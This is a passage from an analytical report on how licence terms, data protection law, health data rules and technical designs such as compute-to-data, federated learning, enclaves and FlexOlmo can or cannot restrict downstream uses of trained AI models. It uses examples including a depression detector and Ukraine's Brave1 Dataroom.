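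The 84% is an imperfect measure of loosening. The best-fitting order puts one OpenRAIL licence after Apache 2.0, so a developer who added bans to an Apache model would count as following the trend. The 14.98% covers all licences, so it can't be used to work out what share of use restrictions disappeared. But Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent model's documentation is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, so restrictions that appear only in the documentation are at risk of being lost.

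The largest measured loss of licence terms comes when programmers put a model into an application. Jewitt and colleagues searched for the names of 9,112 popular models in Python programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They analysed the programs to confirm that each one loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They then used a licence-detection tool to identify the terms in each of about 136,000 code repositories, and checked each pair of licences for conflicts using their own set of rules and two older sets.

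| Handover | Links checked | Conflicts under Jewitt and colleagues' rules | Under rules from an EU licensing tool | Under rules from an earlier academic audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The 35.5% represents 128,568 links, and in 85% of these a model with a machine-learning licence ended up in an application with permissive terms. The older rules miss nearly all of them because they were designed for ordinary software and do not cover use bans. The 35.5% figure therefore depends heavily on treating a missing use ban as a conflict. That seems right for behavioural-use licences, since they expressly require the next agreement to repeat the bans.

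Many of the 362,424 links involve models whose licences were already permissive and had no use restriction to lose, so 35.5% is not the chance that a given restriction disappears. Among models with machine-learning licences, only 0.4% of links led to an application with a licence of the same kind, so these licences were almost always lost. However, a program that loads a model by name typically downloads it from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. Someone who runs the program may therefore be able to find the terms even though the programmer left them out, but a contractor who buys a finished product with the weights inside may not.

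Even a moderate loss adds up over several handovers. As a purely hypothetical illustration, suppose that 35.5% of restrictions vanished at each of three transfers, independently of one another. The share still standing would be

(1 − 0.355)³ = 0.645³ ≈ 0.27

or about 27%. A fourth transfer, as in the Pokémon Go chain, would leave about 17%. The calculation assumes that nobody restores a lost term, which is realistic, since later recipients have usually never seen it.

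Carelessness probably explains much of the loss. The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues assembled 124,278 supply chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, and examined the 28,724 in which all three had permissive licences. These licences banned no uses and required only that people include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, which takes a minute and costs nothing. Yet 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. When a model came with complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications built on it preserved its notice. Developers who forget such a small duty are unlikely to do better with a flow-down clause that might lose them customers.

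Much of this would be easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 audit found that in 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, the programmer could have chosen a licence compatible with all the upstream terms. A tool that suggested such a licence would help programmers who forget the terms, but it would not stop a seller from dropping the ban on purpose.

### Whether the bans are worth writing

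Critics first object that the wording is vague. A ban on use "for weaponry or warfare" plainly covers a missile, but less clearly covers navigation software on an army's supply drone or a map that soldiers use for flood relief. The lists of banned uses also differ between licences. McDuff and colleagues found 22 distinct restrictions in the seven licences they compared in 2024, and a developer who combines material under two licences will probably have to obey the stricter set. Chae and colleagues report a further complaint, that private companies write these rules unilaterally.

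A second objection comes from the open-source movement, whose standard definition forbids licences to discriminate against any field of use. The RAIL Initiative concedes that its licences are not open source by this definition. The GPL, the best-known copyleft licence, does not let anyone add further restrictions, so a developer may be unable to combine GPL code with OpenRAIL material. Chae and colleagues think the rights granted by Apache 2.0 are too broad to leave room for a separate list of banned uses. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and neither the licence nor the models' documentation mentions the policy. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models. If a developer bound by a data holder's ban released a model in the same way, the ban would probably have no effect on anyone who downloaded the model.

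Defenders reply that the realistic alternatives are often worse. Few researchers can afford a lawyer to draft a custom agreement, so without a ready-made licence they have to release a model with no restrictions or keep it to themselves. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen responsible AI licences, and they commonly described a tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about its use. Standard clauses resolve part of the complaint about wording, because people can learn what a clause means once and recognise it elsewhere. The generator and a recent standard from the engineering body IEEE both serve this purpose.

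They also argue that a ban can shape behaviour without a lawsuit. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could delist models linked to repeated misuse and make well-governed ones more visible. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, has stated a preference for open models whose licences rule out unethical uses, which suggests that institutions pay attention to such terms. The argument is convincing for developers who depend on hosting sites such as Hugging Face or care about their standing among researchers. It is much less convincing for a defence contractor, whose customers want the use that the licence forbids and may well think better of the company for providing it.

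The defenders' best argument is that a written ban gives the licensor grounds to act, which it would otherwise lack, if it learns of a violation such as a model guiding drones. Under a model licence, the licensor is the developer, not the data holder. A data holder who wants those grounds for herself has to license the data on terms that count trained models as derivatives, as AI2 did with Dolma, and find a developer willing to accept them.

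## Purpose limits in data protection and health data law

A licence term binds only developers who agree to it or who need the licence to copy the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds organisations that handle personal data whether or not they have signed anything. Its purpose limitation principle resembles a use restriction in a licence. An organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

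The principle covers only information about identifiable people, so it can help a patient whose voice is on a recording but not a company that sells sensor readings. It protects the data subject rather than the data holder. A hospital that holds patients' records is a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data, so the principle limits what the hospital itself may do with those records.

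### How far a purpose can stretch

The GDPR allows a controller to reuse personal data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Under Article 6(4), the controller considers how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards it has. It can skip this test if those people consent to the new purpose or if certain laws authorise it. Scientific research generally counts as compatible if safeguards are in place.

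Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, give the example of a retailer that collects addresses to deliver parcels and later uses them to train a system that recommends products. Because the purpose is new, the retailer has to apply the test. They also doubt that "machine learning" can count as a purpose, because customers need to be able to foresee what will happen to their data. If they are right, a hospital that tells patients it will use their recordings "to train AI" has not specified its purpose clearly enough.

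The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, takes a similar position in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Authorities should expect a developer to explain what type of model it is building, what the model should do, and any plans to sell it or pass it on. A developer may not know the exact use at the start, but the EDPB thinks some of the context should already be clear. A developer that planned to sell to armed forces would presumably have to say so.

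### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a model's weights are anonymous, purpose limitation therefore does not apply to the model, even if it applied to the training data. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered that December that it does not always do so, and that authorities must decide case by case.

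A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, it is very unlikely that anyone will extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, by querying the model. The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. Some models fail this test because of what they are designed to do, such as one tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

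This test is broader than the copyright test in the London and Munich cases, which depended on whether a model stored or could reproduce protected works. Under the EDPB's approach, personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights in a form unlike the original records. Even inaccurate information about a person can count as personal data if someone can infer it from the model. The burden of proof also helps data subjects, because a developer that claims anonymity must document its precautions and its tests against known attacks. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

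Training methods that protect a patient's privacy can also weaken the legal limits on how the model is used. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence, makes the weights more likely to be anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR's purpose limits. Publishing the weights can have the opposite effect. Anyone can then attack the model by any method, so an authority may demand more evidence of anonymity than it would for a model that only employees can reach. The GDPR may therefore continue to apply to a public model that leaks personal data, but not to a private model carefully built to prevent leaks.

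### Deploying a model that someone trained unlawfully

The Irish authority also asked what happens if a developer had no legal basis for using the personal data. The EDPB's answer depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who deploys it.

Suppose a hospital unlawfully trains a speech model that retains information about its patients, and the same hospital then uses the model. An authority can fine the hospital, restrict the processing or, if milder measures are not enough, order it to erase the model. Such an order would also affect the hospital's use of the model. Without an order, the authority has to judge whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the hospital relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that weighs its needs against people's rights, the unlawful training is one of the factors to weigh.

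If another company deploys the same model, it has to make its own checks. The EDPB expects it to look into where the data came from and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement, and to check more thoroughly if the deployment creates greater risks for the people in the training data. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat that declaration as conclusive. The GDPR therefore places a duty on a deployer that made no promise to anyone, which a contract cannot do.

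The duty largely disappears if the hospital anonymised the model before deployment. An authority can still act against the hospital over the training, but the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running a model that processes no personal data. The GDPR does cover the processing of any new personal data the deployer feeds in, such as a caller's voice, but the earlier breach should not make that processing unlawful.

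The EDPB limited this part of the opinion to training without a legal basis. It left out the rules on compatible purposes, although it noted that they may matter, so it did not settle what happens when a developer trains a model lawfully and later sells it to a new kind of customer, as in the photographer's example. If the weights still contain personal data, selling them is presumably a further use of that data, and the compatibility test should apply. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not hold the buyer to the original purpose.

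### A purpose limit for the model itself

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, want to close this gap by attaching the purpose to the model. Their project *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, which led to a journal article in 2025, starts from a model that detects depression in speech. Medical researchers train it on recordings of volunteer psychiatric patients, many of whom agree because the model could improve diagnosis. The model then reaches a company that builds systems to evaluate job interviews, and it can help an employer reject applicants who sound depressed. In an interview for heise online's *AI models*, Mühlhoff said that such systems are already in demand in personnel management.

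If the researchers have anonymised the weights, the GDPR does not restrict the transfer. It applies again when the company tests an applicant, because a prediction that she has depression is personal data about her. But the purpose the patients consented to does not limit this use of the model, since the applicant was not one of them. She could refuse the test, but that may end her application.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. The first would allow people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset to be able to prove the data's original purpose and keep the model to it. The second rule would also cover anonymised datasets. Otherwise, the recruitment company could obtain the anonymised recordings and train its own detector.

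The developer would have to state the model's purpose, such as medical care, before training, and check that it fits the purpose of each dataset. If the data came through intermediaries, the developer would have to trace it back to its source. It would also have to assess other possible uses of the model, including unintended ones. If any of these uses were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority, which would record it in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's definition of high-risk uses includes the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, and uses that could affect large numbers of people. They suggest that the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, check whether later uses match the registered purpose.

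Anyone who used, modified or republished the model would be legally required to keep to its stated purpose, even if an earlier seller had left the restriction out of a contract. A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a registered model would have to wait for the authority's decision. The authority could require "hosted access" instead of publication, so that the developer could turn away users with other purposes.

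This would bind a distant deployer far better than a flow-down clause does, but breaches would still be hard to detect. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that a buyer could build the detector into a larger risk-scoring system that never displays or stores the predicted illness. A public register would record the model's purpose, but not every company running a copy.

The proposal would hold everyone to the purpose for which the data was collected, mainly to protect third parties such as the job applicant. It would not let a patient add her own conditions either. Ruschemeier told heise online that consent and objection are the wrong instruments, because a patient who agrees to share her data unknowingly decides for everyone on whom the model might be used.

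### General-purpose models and the cost to research

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single purpose to declare, which is a serious problem for the first rule. If *P*₁ is the set of purposes for which the first dataset was collected, *P*₂ the set for the second, and so on up to *n* datasets, a literal reading permits only the uses in

*P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

which are the purposes that all the datasets share. Adding a dataset can only keep this set the same or shrink it. A detector trained on one hospital's recordings has a clear purpose. A chatbot trained on billions of web pages may be left with none, since people published those pages for countless reasons.

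Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier sometimes ask only that purposes be compatible, which is more workable. But they criticise the GDPR's own compatibility criteria as insubstantial and object that companies apply the test to themselves. Their version would at least give an authority a documented purpose to check.

For general-purpose models, they rely mostly on supervision. Exceptionally large models would normally have to go on the register, and the authority could require hosted access for models that would otherwise be published. They reject the AI Act's use of computing power as a measure of "systemic risk", because smaller models can also cause widespread harm. Ruschemeier told heise online that large technology companies should train only on data whose origin they can prove, though she was not "particularly hopeful" about the industry's conduct.

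A chatbot's developer still has no usable purpose to state, because "general assistance" would permit almost any use and a short list of approved tasks would rule out much of what people do with chatbots. The proposal works much better for specialised models, where a change of purpose is easy to recognise.

A second objection is that purpose limits hinder research, because data mining often produces findings that nobody was looking for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their proposal restricts what happens to the resulting model and leaves researchers free to explore the data. They would keep the GDPR's privileges for research, but would require models built under those privileges to stay in research. They also expect the limits to help studies recruit volunteers, since people may stop volunteering if insurers end up using their data. Their cautionary example is UK Biobank, a large British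 research database that shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

The argument about trust is plausible, but they support it with reasoning, not measurements. The paperwork would be a real burden for a small research group, which would have to foresee misuse by strangers and perhaps wait for permission to publish. Ruschemeier concedes in the heise interview that datasets are much harder to regulate than models. She sees no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data in general, because a legislator has to show a risk of harm before restricting people's freedom. This makes the second rule, on training datasets, more vulnerable than the first.

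### The European Health Data Space

For health data, the EU has already enacted a list of permitted and prohibited purposes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the European Health Data Space* (2025/327) gives people more control over their electronic health records and opens health data to "secondary use", such as research and policymaking. Hospitals and other data holders will have to make listed categories of data available, so a hospital cannot veto an approved project because it dislikes the purpose. Patients can opt out of secondary use, with some exceptions, but they cannot attach conditions.

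The regulation entered into force in March 2025. Most of its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some categories, including genetic data, from March 2031.

Anyone who wants access to the data will apply to a national health data access body and explain the intended use. If the body approves, it issues a permit, and the applicant works on the data in a secure environment. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding document from a joint project of European health authorities, explains how these bodies might judge applications.

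Article 53 permits six purposes. Three are reserved for public bodies and those acting for them: protecting public or occupational health, making policy and regulations, and producing official statistics. The others are education in the health and care sectors, scientific research, and improving the delivery of care. Research can include training AI if the project has scientific rigour and is relevant to public health. The list is exhaustive, so an access body should refuse any other purpose, even if no other article prohibits it.

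Article 54 then prohibits particular uses, including decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data, discrimination in job offers or insurance, marketing, and activities that conflict with national ethics rules. Article 54(d) prohibits using the data to develop products or services that may harm individuals, public health or society, and lists "weaponry" as an example, alongside illicit drugs, alcohol and tobacco. This does not rule out all military use. An army medical service that wanted to improve the treatment of wounded soldiers might well have a permitted purpose.

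Andacheh and colleagues advise access bodies to look past an applicant's stated aim. One of their examples is a tobacco company that describes its project as improving product safety while studying how to keep smokers using its products. They would treat this as prohibited even if the new product were somewhat less harmful. They also recommend considering foreseeable later uses, including whether a company could reuse the data or findings elsewhere in its corporate group. The same reasoning could justify refusing a defence company whose proposal looked medical but whose results would mainly improve a weapon.

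If a user processes the data for a prohibited purpose, an access body can fine it up to €20 million or, for a company, up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The body can also revoke the permit and exclude the user from further access for up to five years. These penalties are serious for a company that depends on health data, but they apply to the user that broke the rules and would not shut down a model that another company was already running.

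### Whether the prohibitions follow a model out

Article 54 does not make clear whether its prohibitions cover a model that has left the secure environment. It lists uses for which it prohibits seeking access to electronic health data, or processing such data obtained through a permit or an approved request, but it does not mention trained models.

The prohibitions arguably still apply to the model. The regulation's definition of electronic health data includes non-personal data, so anonymity alone does not end the protection, whereas under the GDPR it does. Andacheh and colleagues say that the marketing ban applies even to anonymised or aggregated data, and that a user breaches it by later reusing research data to plan sales. If weights trained on health data also count as electronic health data, the permit holder could not use them to develop a weapon either.

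But a set of weights is not obviously health data. It may contain no record of any patient, and a company that buys the model has not obtained health data through a permit of its own. It is safer for a data holder to assume that the prohibitions bind the permit holder during the project and in any later use of the data, but may not bind a buyer of the finished model. Ruschemeier similarly said in the heise interview that it is unclear how anyone will control further use of anonymised data, since passing it to a third party is not in itself a prohibited use.

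The rules on discrimination have the same gap. Article 54(a) concerns decisions about people based on "their" health data, and 54(b) concerns discrimination based on the health data obtained. A recruiter who ran the depression detector on a job applicant would be using the applicant's voice and a model trained on other people's records. An access body would probably refuse a permit to anyone who openly proposed such a product, because hiring is outside Article 53 and the product could harm individuals. But if a hospital trained the detector for diagnosis and sold it three years later, neither rule would clearly prohibit the recruiter from using it.

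An access body could try to prevent this by making the permit conditional on a flow-down clause that repeats the Article 54 prohibitions, but later sellers often drop such clauses. The access body would also have to discover any breach. Andacheh and colleagues expect access bodies to detect mainly large or systematic violations. They report that companies linked to the tobacco industry have already obtained data for supposed research into the causes of cancer, and add that the regulation does not specify how long access bodies must keep monitoring users.

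## Training where the data is kept

The secure environments of the European Health Data Space are one form of compute-to-data, an arrangement in which a developer sends its training program to the data and only approved results leave. A hospital could let a company train a depression detector on recordings of psychiatric patients this way without handing over the recordings, so it would not have to trust the company's promises about them. But the trained detector is also a result, and the company will usually want to take it away.

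### A compute-to-data job

Ocean Protocol makes software for data markets that record their sales on a blockchain. Its *Workflow* divides a compute-to-data job into 36 steps, which amount to four stages for the hospital.

1. The hospital lists its recordings for computing but not for download. By default no program may run on them, according to Ocean Protocol's *Datasets & Algorithms*. The hospital then approves particular programs and registers a checksum for each, a short code calculated from the program's files that changes if anyone edits them.
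2. The company picks the recordings and an approved program, and pays. The hospital's server checks the orders.
3. The server sets up an isolated workspace, loads copies of the recordings and the program, and runs the program. It stops the job if it exceeds a time limit.
4. The server uploads the output, deletes the workspace and hands the output to the company.

The hospital has the most control in the first stage. Besides approving programs, it can decide whether they may use a network while they run and whether customers may submit code that nobody has approved, which Ocean Protocol's *Compute Options* warns makes it easier for data to escape. Its control ends in the fourth stage, when the company receives the output. None of the 36 steps has the hospital inspect that output first. Ocean Protocol's *Compute Endpoints* lists a job status called "Filtering results", but does not explain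 what the filter removes. (All this describes what Ocean Protocol calls its legacy service, which it plans to follow with a second version.)

The hospital therefore has to judge the output in advance by examining the program. Ocean Protocol's technical white paper reduces this to whether the program leaks only a negligible amount of personal information. The hospital might read the code or test it in a sandbox. This is a sensible way to protect the recordings, but it reveals little about how the model will later be used, because the same code can train a depression detector for a clinic or for a recruitment company.

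The hospital could also choose its customers. The white paper describes lists of allowed and blocked customers, but at first the software could identify them only by their addresses on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can create a new address, so a recruiter on the blocked list could presumably return under a different one. The hospital would need another way to find out who its customers are.

The design also affects what the company takes away. In the white paper's basic version, the data holder keeps both the data and the trained model, and the company sends in new inputs and sees only the predictions. A variant lets the company download the model, but the condition is again about leaks. The holder must think the model unlikely to leak personal information, for instance because it is a small neural network.

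In Ocean Protocol's coding tutorial, *Compute Flow*, the customer downloads the result of a small modelling job and is told, "You can use the result however you like." This is true of the software, which has no setting that controls the result after delivery. But the sentence is a remark to programmers rather than a licence term, and a hospital could still attach a contract that limits how the result is used.

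### A round of federated learning

One hospital may have too few recordings to train a good detector. Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model together by sharing model updates but not data. Google researchers described the standard method, federated averaging, in 2016. In each round, a coordinator sends the current weights to every hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own recordings for a while and sends back the new weights. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and starts the next round from the average.

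If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ recordings and returns the weights *w*ₖ, and the *K* hospitals have *n* recordings in total, the new weights are

*w*(new) = (*n*₁/*n*)·*w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*)·*w*₂ + … + (*n*_K/*n*)·*w*_K

Take a single weight that starts the round at 0.50, and three hospitals.

| Hospital | Recordings | Weight after local training | Share of data × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
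| B | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| All | 10,000 | | **0.57** |

The next round starts from 0.57. Hospital A decides whether to take part, which recordings to use and whether to send its update. Its control ends once it sends the update. Suppose A learns after this round that the coordinator is negotiating with a recruitment company, and withdraws. B and C alone would have produced a weight of about 0.53, but they continue training from 0.57. A's withdrawal does not remove its influence on the model, though later rounds may dilute it.

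A privacy safeguard can make A's contribution harder to remove. Updates can reveal something about the recordings behind them, so many projects use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that shows the coordinator only the combined total. The coordinator never sees A's 0.90, so it cannot subtract that number later without A's help.

Federated learning also tends to spread the model more widely than compute-to-data does. A single hospital that hosts a compute-to-data job can refuse to release the detector. In the federated version, B, C and the coordinator all receive the averaged weights during training, and any of them could pass a copy on. A needs each of them to promise not to, in an agreement signed before the first round.

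### Checks before a model leaves

Staff at Britain's trusted research environments check outputs more thoroughly than Ocean Protocol's software does. Approved researchers log in remotely to analyse records that the environment has stripped of names, and they have no internet access while they work. They can normally take out only summaries, such as tables and graphs, after staff have checked that these do not expose anyone.

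Trained models are much harder to check than tables, because staff can see when a table singles out one patient, but nobody can read through millions of weights. Some models also store their training examples outright. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, show a very simple model whose saved description includes all four observations used to train it. They add that nobody has settled how close a reconstruction must be to count as a disclosure. Even an imperfect copy of a scan, for example, might let a doctor recognise an unusual tumour.

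In DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the GRAIMATTER project advised research environments to hold some data back from researchers and use it to test the finished model. If the model's predictions are noticeably more confident for people in the training data than for similar people who weren't, an outsider could work out whose data was used. The project also recommended that staff run simulated attacks, and that extra controls apply to models that store training examples and to large models such as deep neural networks.

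These checks are meant to protect personal data, so a depression detector could pass all of them and still be given to a recruiter. Ritchie and colleagues say that a model's intended use carries its own risks, which GRAIMATTER explored, but they leave those risks out of their paper on how environments should manage outputs.

The environments do consider purpose at the start, because a project must be approved as being in the public interest. This is an advantage over an ordinary licence, because a committee can turn away a recruitment company or an arms manufacturer before any training happens, without relying on anyone to keep a promise. But the committee judges the project, and the model may stay in use for years after the project ends. Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues, who worked on GRAIMATTER's legal and ethical side, warn in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and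 UK health data* (2023) that responsibility becomes unclear once a model has left. They mention that researchers may publish models on open sites such as GitHub, where the committee's decision would have no practical effect.

To control models after release, DARE UK recommends contracts that set out who is responsible for any limits on querying a model, and extra clauses in its users' licences. It also recommends that public registers of data use cover trained models and the controls on them. A register would help a patient or journalist find out that a model exists, which the Pokémon Go players could not easily do. As with any licence, the extra clauses can be lost when one recipient passes the model to another.

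Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, has a blunter export rule. Its *AI/ML Model Requirements* (2025) allow researchers to export "traditional" models such as decision trees and random forests, but no deep learning or generative models. This rule is easy to apply, and it keeps the models most likely to have room for memorised records on the platform. But as Ritchie and colleagues point out, the permitted list includes k-nearest neighbours, which stores its training examples and compares new cases with them. The rule is even cruder as a limit on use, since it would block an image-recognition network whether it was meant for a hospital or a drone, but would allow a random forest that screens job applicants.

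The European Health Data Space also focuses on whether results are anonymous when they are exported. According to *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (Schlünder, Bodi and colleagues, 2025), only anonymised results may leave that environment, and only after the access body has authorised them.

Compute-to-data and federated learning mostly stop people copying the data, as their designers intend. They also let a data holder refuse a customer or a project before training. If the trained model then leaves the data holder's systems, neither method offers a technical way to restrict its use.

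### Keeping the model, or part of it

The simplest way to keep control of a model is not to export it. In Ocean Protocol's basic design, the hospital runs the detector itself and can cut off a customer at any time. The hospital must therefore pay to run the service and watch for misuse. A determined customer could also send in many recordings, collect the scores and use them to train an imitation of the detector. Limiting the number of queries slows this down but doesn't help the hospital see why a customer wants a particular score.

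MELLODDY, a European research project that ran from 2019 to 2022, kept only part of each model private. Ten competing drug companies wanted to predict how molecules would behave in laboratory tests, and each had years of results that it would not show the others. They used federated learning to train a shared trunk, the lower part of a neural network, which turned the description of a molecule into a list of features. Each company trained and kept private its own head, the upper part, which turned those features into predictions for that company's tests. The project reported modest improvements in prediction.

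This kept the companies' data and the purpose of their tests secret from one another. It gave each company much less say over how the others used what they had learned, because every company received the trunk, which depended on everyone's data. If one company had objected to a rival's research programme, it could not have withdrawn its contribution from the rival's copy. Keeping its own head private would not have helped either, since the rival had its own head.

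A private part restricts use only if the model is useless without it and others cannot easily replace it. A recruitment company that obtained a shared trunk for analysing speech could probably train a new head on a fairly small set of labelled recordings, which is much easier than building the whole detector. MELLODDY could accept this weakness because its members were few, had signed the same agreement and all wanted to develop drugs. FlexOlmo, a language model from AI2, is also split by data source, but its parts can be switched off.

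An enclave allows the model to leave while its weights stay locked. It is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes running AI models in such hardware, under the general name of confidential computing. An arrangement for the depression detector could work like this:

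1. The company trains the detector inside an enclave, which encrypts the finished weights before they leave.
2. A clinic that wants to use the detector installs the encrypted weights and an approved program on its own machine, which starts the program in an enclave.
3. The chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program.
4. A key server checks the statement and sends the decryption key to the enclave only if the program is on its list.
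5. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave. The clinic can submit recordings and read the scores, but cannot copy the weights or load them into another program.

Whoever runs the key server decides who may use the model. The hospital could run it, but only if the company agreed. The "model owner" in Anthropic's paper is usually the organisation that trained the model, which by default would be the company. If the hospital holds the keys, its control can continue after the export. It could issue keys that expire each month, cap the number of recordings the program will score, and refuse to renew the key of a clinic that breaks the rules.

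The enclave can guarantee that the approved program is running, but not what it is being used for. The program receives a voice recording and returns a score, and the recording doesn't show whether the speaker is a patient or a job applicant. The hospital could require a doctor's digital signature on every recording, which would stop a recruiter working without a doctor, but not a clinic that screens applicants on the side. A drone that has to fly without a data link would need the key on board before take-off, so the key holder could prevent the drone's next flight but not interrupt the current one.

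Enclaves also depend on hardware held by the person they are meant to restrain. In October 2025, academic researchers published the TEE.fail attack, which extracted secrets from recent Intel and AMD enclaves by attaching a device to the computer's memory. A clinic is unlikely to try this, but a military laboratory that has captured or bought a machine might.

### Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine runs a secure training environment in which the data holder wants military use but restricts who may benefit from it. Hubina (2026) reported in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* that the government opened this environment, the Brave1 Dataroom, in January 2026. It is named after Brave1, a state-backed group that supports defence start-ups, and runs on software from the US company Palantir. Developers use it to train models on ordinary and thermal images of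 aerial targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. The images were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors.

The government has said publicly that it decides which datasets to put in the Brave1 Dataroom, and that only Ukrainian defence developers that have passed a security check may use them. More than 100 companies had access by June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

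Much less is public about the models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* refers to companies training "their own AI models", which suggests that the companies keep them. Neither the ministry's June statement nor Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* explains who owns a trained model, whether anyone checks it before it leaves the room, or whether the ministry can order a company to stop using it. Digital State UA reports that the room may later be used to share proven algorithms with allies. At least some of the models must leave the room, because interceptors have to keep working under jamming.

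Ukraine has published more about a sister platform, Avengers Labs, which has 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. Companies must sign a licensing agreement with the ministry and show that their owners and managers have no ties to Russia, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026). The companies train their models on the platform without direct access to the underlying databases, according to the prime minister, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026).

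The rules come from a government resolution of March 2026, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Each agreement must set the territory and period of permitted use, confidentiality terms, liability for breaches and a procedure for monitoring whether the company complies. These terms apply to the ministry's software, but Asters does not say whether they also apply to a trained model or who owns that model.

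The resolution counts AI models developed in the project as military goods, and the ministry needs a permit from the State Export Control Service to export them. Asters concludes that international transfers of such products remain subject to state control. A hospital or a photographer has no comparable power, because export control is public law and applies to the product even if a contract doesn't mention it. The ministry links the resolution to Avengers Labs, and Asters does not mention the Dataroom, so it is unclear whether this procedure covers models trained there. Ukraine's general rules on arms exports may cover them anyway.

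Foreign governments are now joining Avengers Labs. Britain signed an agreement for access in August 2026 and is considering using the data "for decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). If a British model trained on the data is installed in British equipment, Ukraine will have no physical way to control where Britain uses it.

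Ukraine would still have some leverage, because the data goes out of date. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, reports that a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a tank, because Russian crews fit their vehicles with cages and improvised armour. If a partner misused its model, Ukraine could cut off its access to new frames, and the model could become less accurate. The hospital could not count on this leverage, since the signs of depression in a voice are unlikely to change much from year to year.

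## Models in which a data source can be switched off

A hospital that has contributed recordings to an ordinary model can't simply take them back, because training adds every source's influence into the same weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, calls this the addition problem in its 2025 paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*. The paper gives the example that 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 both equal 7, so someone who sees only the 7 cannot tell which pair produced it.

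The alternative is to store the 1 and the 6 separately and add them only when someone needs the total. FlexOlmo, AI2's language model with removable parts, works roughly this way.

### How FlexOlmo keeps sources apart

FlexOlmo consists of 32 blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer lets the words of a text influence one another, and a feedforward network then processes each word or word fragment (a "token") on its own. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feedforward network with several, called experts, and adds a router that picks which of them to use for each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together on all the data, mainly to make large models cheaper to run. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, train them separately:

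1. The developer trains a public model on unrestricted web text and gives a copy to every data owner.
2. Each owner builds a small model with two experts, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one of them, along with the attention layers, and trains the other on its own data.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers, called a router embedding, that indicates which text the new expert suits. The list starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
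4. The owner hands over the expert and its embedding but keeps the data. The developer places all the experts side by side and stacks their embeddings to form the router.

The frozen public expert gives the other experts a common reference, so they work together even though their owners trained them separately. In a small-scale test with four data sources, leaving out this coordination cut the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

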